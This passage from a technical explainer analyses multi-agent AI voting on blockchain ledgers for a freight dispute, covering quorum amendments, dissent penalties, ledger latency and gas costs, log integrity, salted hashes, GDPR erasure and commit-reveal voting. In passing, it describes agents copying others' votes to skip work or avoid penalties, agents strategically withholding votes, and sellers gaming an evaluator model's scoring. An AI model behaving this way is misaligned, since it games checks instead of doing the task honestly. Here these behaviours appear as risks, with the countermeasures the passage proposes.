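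An amendment could remove any agent that has been silent for 30 days and recalculate the quorum. If four agents remained, the quorum would be three and the group could tolerate one Byzantine member. But the original group could tolerate two Byzantine members, and both might be among the remaining four. Two quorums of three might then share only those two agents, so the group could approve two conflicting results. An attacker could also shrink the group by knocking honest agents offline. The amendment would therefore need a way to admit replacements, and somebody would have to choose them.

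A **fixed penalty for dissent** can drive out the best agent. Suppose each agent deposits 100 tokens and loses 10 whenever it votes with the minority. If one company's agent switches to a newer model and correctly reads ten blurred packing lists that the others misread, it loses its whole deposit and can no longer vote. Dedaub's test showed that different agents notice different things, since together they found far more bugs than the typical agent did.

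The contract's author could have allowed for refunds when later evidence proves the minority right. The contract would then need an agreed source of evidence, such as the warehouse's count, and a deadline after which fines become final. It would also have to hold the fines until that deadline. If it shared them among the majority at once, as the robot swarm's contract did with lost tokens, the agents that profit from the penalty would also vote on whether to change it.

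A fixed evaluator role ties the group to one model's abilities. In Dedaub's test, the share of serious bugs that a typical agent found almost doubled in about four months, so an evaluator written into a contract in June would soon have been outdated. Sellers might also learn which phrases get high scores from that model.

The companies could replace the evaluator by testing candidates on past shipments whose true counts they know, publishing the scores and waiting a week before switching. Whoever chose those shipments could favour a lenient model, so the freight company and the retailer would both need to help choose them. Disputes already under way should stay with the old evaluator, because otherwise the losing side would have a reason to demand a new one.

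Companies that trade one shipment at a time can avoid most amendments by using a short-term contract for each shipment. The freight contract could hold $800 for 30 days and return it to the retailer if the agents have not approved the payment by then. The next shipment would get a new contract with corrected rules. Nobody would need a special key, and a bad rule could cost at most one payment. But the freight company would carry more of the risk. If it delivered all 400 lamps and the agents failed to reach a quorum, the retailer would keep the lamps and get its money back.

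## Time, fees and privacy: one agent task on four kinds of ledger

If the companies use a new contract for every shipment, they also have to write to the ledger each time. Every entry takes time, may incur a fee and may reveal information to outsiders. To estimate these effects, suppose the seven freight agents discuss a disputed delivery for three rounds. In each round, every agent writes one message of 10 kilobytes (about 1,600 words) and casts one vote. They also make 200 tool calls, such as opening a scan or querying the warehouse's stock system.

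That comes to 242 entries, and the 21 messages alone take up 210 kilobytes. The companies could put the entries in a signed log on one company's computer, on a permissioned chain that all seven run, on a layer 2 chain such as Base, or on Ethereum itself.

### How long the agents wait

This example assumes that a model takes 30 seconds to write a message and 10 seconds to vote, that the seven agents work in parallel, and that the tool calls run one after another at 50 milliseconds each. Without a ledger, the task takes about 2 minutes 10 seconds. These are round numbers, and many systems are slower. The consensus phase of DecentLLMs, for example, took 221 seconds for a single question.

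A local log such as PunkGo adds an entry in about a millisecond. The members of a permissioned chain choose its block time, often a second or two, and most such chains treat a block as final once a quorum has signed it.

*Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) reports that Base produces a block every two seconds and, since July 2025, has fixed the order of transactions every 200 milliseconds within each block. Base planned to make 200 milliseconds the official block time in October 2026. The 200-millisecond confirmation is not final, because it comes only from the computer that orders Base's transactions. An entry gets Ethereum's protection later, once Base has posted it to Ethereum and Ethereum has finalised it.

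Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, but an entry takes roughly 13 to 19 minutes to become final. This is because Ethereum groups its blocks into epochs of 32, which last 6.4 minutes, and normally finalises a block two epochs after its own epoch ends.

The table shows the added delay if the agents wait for the ledger. Six waits are enough for the discussion, one after the messages and one after the votes in each round. Waiting after every tool call adds 200 more waits.

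| Ledger | One wait | Six waits | 200 waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local signed log | 1 ms | 6 ms | 0.2 s |
| Base, early confirmation | 0.2 s | 1.2 s | 40 s |
| Base, full block | 2 s | 12 s | 6 min 40 s |
| Permissioned chain with two-second blocks | 2 s | 12 s | 6 min 40 s |
| Ethereum, next block | 12 s | 72 s | 40 min |
| Ethereum, final | About 16 min | About 1 h 36 min | More than 2 days |

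In the first four rows, the wait adds less than 10% to the time the discussion task takes, so it hardly matters. Waiting for Ethereum's next block adds more than 50%, though this would be minor if each model took five minutes to respond. Waiting for finality in every round makes the task more than 40 times as long.

Recording delays matter more for tool calls because the calls are so short. An agent that waits two seconds to record a 50-millisecond call spends about 98% of its time waiting. Capacity is also limited. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* counted 12,877 transactions in 40 blocks on 26 November 2026, or about 27 per second across the entire network. PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second on one desktop computer.

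The agents can avoid nearly all of this delay by writing to the ledger in the background, but then the ledger can't stop an action, because the agent has already sent the email or made the payment by the time the entry appears. A crash can destroy entries that are still waiting to be written, and an intruder can change them. On Ethereum, the network can also replace a recent block, and an agent that has acted on a vote in that block can't undo the action.

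A reasonable compromise is to wait only before actions that are hard to undo. If the agents delay only the $800 payment until the last votes are final, waiting adds about 16 minutes to the task instead of more than two days.

### Storing a message or its hash

Ethereum contracts store data in slots of 32 bytes. CoinLab puts the charge for writing to a new slot at 22,100 gas. A message of 10,000 bytes fills 313 slots:

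313 × 22,100 = 6,917,300 gas

The message's hash fits in one slot and costs 22,100 gas. On 26 November, the median gas price was 0.062 gwei and ether cost $1,692, so the message cost

6,917,300 × 0.062 gwei × $1,692 per ether ≈ $0.73

and the hash about a quarter of a cent. The message costs 313 times as much as the hash at any gas price.

The price itself varies widely. Coinpaprika's *Ethereum gas fees in 2026* gives daily averages of 0.43 to 0.50 gwei for January, seven or eight times the November figure. A user's post on the website of the exchange OKX puts the price on 5 February at about 4.2 gwei, 68 times the November figure. The post is a weak source, but YCharts' *Ethereum Average Transaction Fee* also records a jump that day, from $0.22 to $1.08 per transaction. November may have been unusually cheap. The dollar figure in the title of EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88%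 Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026) is the network's weekly revenue at the end of that month.

The next table prices the whole task on Ethereum. For February it uses an ether price of $1,938, from the end of that month.

| What the companies store | Gas | Cost on 26 November | Cost on 5 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages, votes and a hash of each tool call | 155 million | $16.28 | $1,268 |
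| One 32-byte value for each of the 242 entries | 10.4 million | $1.09 | $85 |
| One hash for the whole task | 91,800 | $0.01 | $0.75 |

The first two rows include the fixed charge of 21,000 gas per transaction, but not the charges for sending the data and running the contract. The second row's figure could double in practice. The third row is based on the gas that the Agent Flight Recorder's anchor used on a test network, about twice the minimum for a transaction that fills one slot.

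For comparison, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports an average cost of $0.22 per decision by a hosted model. At that price, the 21 messages and 21 votes would cost about $9. This is only a rough guide, because Jing's most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. Still, one hash per task adds very little to the models' bill. Storing the full text could cost far more than the models, and on 5 February it would also have cost more than the $800 shipment.

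A contract's storage is expensive because every computer that keeps the current state of the chain has to hold it indefinitely. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that this state took up about 390 gibibytes in January 2026. After Ethereum doubled the gas limit of a block to 60 million, the amount added each day more than tripled. The paper estimates that with a limit of 200 million, the state would within a year pass 650 gibibytes, the size at which the computers begin to slow down.

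Their proposal therefore raises the main charge for a new slot from 20,000 gas to 97,920. A 10-kilobyte message would then use about 31 million gas. Today a block can hold at most 87 kilobytes of new slots, so the agents' messages would fill nearly two and a half blocks. Under the new rules, a block with a limit of 200 million gas could hold only 65 kilobytes. The dollar cost is harder to predict because larger blocks may lower the price of gas.

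The change is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Schedules Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet for Dec. 15* (2026) gives mid-January 2027 as the earliest date for the main network. An Ethereum engineer estimated that the new prices could make 10,000 to 15,000 of about 90 million existing contracts fail or run out of gas. So a contract that nobody can amend may still stop working when the network changes its prices, which is another reason to give the freight contract an expiry date.

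Companies that want the full text on Ethereum can send it as transaction data instead of storing it in a contract. People can still read the data afterward, though contracts can't access it in later transactions. A transaction that carries mostly data costs up to 40 gas per byte, so a message needs about 400,000 gas, or 4 cents at November's prices. Ethereum Improvement Proposals lists a planned increase to 64 gas per byte, which would still be far cheaper than contract storage.

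Coinpaprika puts the price of a simple layer-2 transfer at about a tenth of a cent, so 242 entries would cost 24 cents. At the median fee for posting a rating on Base, they would cost about 65 cents. At the gas price of 0.01 gwei that the Flight Recorder's designers assumed, storing the full messages would cost about $2.60 in execution fees, plus the charge for posting the data to Ethereum.

Layer 2 chains keep that second charge down by using blobs, which are batches of data that Ethereum's computers need to keep for only about 18 days. But blob prices can jump. *Ethereum se tensa, los blobs suben 400% y los rollups pagan* (Maldonado, 2026) reports a 400% rise on 4 October.

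A permissioned chain usually charges no fee per entry, but its members have to run the computers. Storing seven copies of the messages takes about 1.5 megabytes and costs almost nothing. Most of the expense is paying staff to keep seven organisations' systems working together. A local log has no fees and doesn't require this coordination.

### Entries that a local log loses

A cheap local log is useful only if it keeps every entry. Jing tested this on a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and writes each check, execution and result to an append-only file. When programs wrote to the file one at a time, it kept every record. It lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were left incomplete.

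A shared log can lose entries even when nobody attacks it, because programs that write to the same file at the same moment can overwrite or interrupt one another. If the seven freight agents shared a log file and lost entries at the rates Jing measured for four to eight writers, between 53 and 76 of their 242 entries would be missing. They would probably lose fewer, since agents that wait for a model's reply seldom write at the same time.

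Jing fixed the fault by making each program lock the file, write its whole record at once and confirm that the record had reached the disk. Nothing was lost in five further tests at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. For a log that takes about a millisecond per entry, this slowdown is small. Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when it read the log, so a separate check has to count them.

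Signatures don't reveal this kind of loss, and the company may not know about it either. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes scoring a log's completeness and integrity separately. The completeness score is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the integrity score rises from no protection to append-only, then hash-chained, then signed. A signed log could get the top integrity score even if a third of its entries were lost before signing.

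Ethereum handles this better because transactions from one account carry serial numbers, and the network won't process number 12 before number 11. A lost transaction therefore holds up all the later ones until someone notices and replaces it. Agents writing to a local log can also number their own entries before sending them, so that a lost entry leaves a visible gap.

Reading the log can also become slow. Jing's system had to look up earlier approvals before it allowed an action, and at first it read the whole file each time. At 50,000 lines, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading backwards from the end cut the time for the newest record to 0.83 milliseconds, but the oldest still took 228, so an attacker could slow the system down by repeatedly asking for very old approvals. At 242 entries per task, the freight agents' log would reach 50,000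 lines after about 207 tasks, so the company should add an index or start a new file before then.

Some of the slowdown in Jing's day-long tests came from the test program, which also read the entire log to find its last line. With both faults corrected, each additional 10,000 lines added about 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 50 originally. These measurements all come from one Windows computer. They are good evidence that such faults occur in a working system, but other software would give different figures.

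### What the entries reveal

An agent's message may contain its prompt, a customer's address or the lowest settlement its company would accept. On a public chain, anyone can read the message, including the company on the other side of the dispute, and nobody can delete it later. On a permissioned chain, all seven companies can read it, and some of them may be competitors.

Encryption hides the text only until the key leaks or somebody breaks the method. A hash can't be run backwards, but an attacker can guess the original text and check whether its hash matches. If the ledger holds the hash of "the container holds 40 lamps", a competitor who knows the format can hash the same sentence with every number from 0 to 10,000, which takes a laptop less than a second. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possibilities, and a single graphics card can try them all within seconds.

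The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the company adds before hashing and keeps secret:

c = H( message ‖ salt )

With a 32-byte salt, the competitor would have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible. Hashing a whole batch into one Merkle root also helps, because an outsider would need to guess every entry in it. But a proof that one entry belongs to the batch reveals the hash of the entry next to it, so each entry still needs its own salt.

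The timing of ledger entries reveals activity even when their contents are secret. If a company's account writes 242 hashes whenever its agents handle a dispute, a competitor can count the disputes. A burst of entries late at night might show that a negotiation has reached its final stage. The company can hide most of this by publishing one root at a fixed time every day, whether or not anything happened, but then its agents' newest entries stay unprotected for up to a day.

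### Erasing a name from a ledger

Some of these entries concern people. The approval at 14:02 names a dispatcher, who may have a right under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, to have the entry erased. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, finalised *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The guidelines make it hard to justify putting agents' messages on a public chain, though they don't forbid the technology.

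The guidelines strongly discourage storing personal data as plain text. They accept that deleting it from a blockchain is rarely practical, since every computer would have to change or delete its copy, but they don't accept this as an excuse for breaking the law. A company that hasn't planned for deletion may have to delete the whole chain. The guidelines also tell organisations to

- explain why they need a blockchain at all, and what the alternatives are
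- use a public chain only if at least one of their purposes requires public access
- prefer a permissioned chain, where it is clearer who is responsible for the data

An anchor might pass the second test if it is meant for an insurer who trusts neither company, but the agents' full messages almost certainly would not, because nothing in a freight dispute requires strangers to read them.

If a company has to put personal data on a chain, the EDPB recommends storing only a proof that the data existed, such as a salted hash, and keeping the data itself elsewhere. It generally considers unsalted hashes insufficient on public chains. Even a salted hash counts as personal data while the company can still link it to a person. Encrypted text also counts, and a wallet address can too.

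This makes erasure possible. When the dispatcher asks, the company deletes the approval, its salt and any other off-chain data that identifies the dispatcher. The chain then holds only a hash that nobody can link to a person. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) explains that the guidelines treat this anonymisation as the substitute when deletion is impracticable.

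But the company can no longer prove that anyone approved the message. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data that a company needs for legal claims, so the company could probably keep the approval while the dispute over the lamps lasts. That exception wouldn't justify keeping every approval forever.

| Ledger | Who can read full entries | How to erase a name |
|---|---|---|
| Local signed log | The company and anyone it shows them to | Delete the text and salt, and keep the hash |
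| Permissioned chain | The members | Every member deletes its copy, or all store only salted hashes |
| Layer 2 or Ethereum | Anyone | Only possible in practice if the chain holds salted hashes and the text is elsewhere |

Smart contracts raise a further problem if they make decisions about people, as when agents vote on whether a customer gets a refund and a contract carries out the result. According to PPC Land, the guidelines say that if this counts as automated decision-making under the GDPR, the customer must be able to contest the result and have a person intervene, even after the contract has run. The company would need a way to pay the refund outside the contract, since the original transaction stays on the chain.

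The guidelines interpret the law, and a court could disagree with them. They also cover only information about people. The GDPR doesn't protect a company's negotiating strategy, so the company itself has to keep it off the chain.

### Votes that nobody can copy

Salted hashes can also keep votes secret until everyone has voted, as GenLayer's encrypted votes do. Otherwise the last of the seven freight agents could read the other six votes and copy the majority to avoid running its model or being penalized for dissent.

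Commit-and-reveal voting prevents this in three steps:

1. Each agent chooses its vote v and a random salt r, and publishes only the hash c = H( v ‖ r ‖ agent's address ).
2. After all seven have committed, or a deadline has passed, each agent publishes v and r.
3. The contract recomputes each hash and counts the votes that match.

The EDPB says that the author of such a commitment should not be able to change the value afterwards, and that nobody should be able to learn the value from the commitment alone. Without the salt, anyone could find the vote by hashing "yes" and "no" and comparing the results with the commitment. If the hash left out the address, an agent could skip the work by copying another agent's commitment, waiting for that agent to reveal its vote and salt, and then publishing the same ones.

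In the freight task, this adds a third wait to each round, because the agents can't reveal until the commitments are in. The three extra waits take 0.6 seconds with Base's early confirmation, 36 seconds if the agents wait for Ethereum's next block, and about 48 minutes if they wait for finality there. The 21 extra transactions would use at least about 900,000 gas if each writes to a new storage slot, which would have cost about 10 cents on Ethereum in late November.

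An agent can still refuse to reveal its vote. Suppose five yes votes are needed and four agents have revealed a yes. A fifth agent that also committed to yes now knows its vote will decide the matter, and it can stay silent if its owner no longer wants a yes. The contract could take the deposit of any agent that doesn't reveal in time, but an honest agent that crashes between committing and revealing would lose its deposit too.

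Secret voting also hides little if the agents have already announced their opinions. In this task, every agent writes a 10-kilobyte message before each vote, and an agent that argues for 400 lamps in its message reveals its vote. The companies could ask the agents to commit to a first vote before they read one another's messages, then let them discuss and vote again. Comparing the two votes would show how many agents changed their minds after reading the others' messages.
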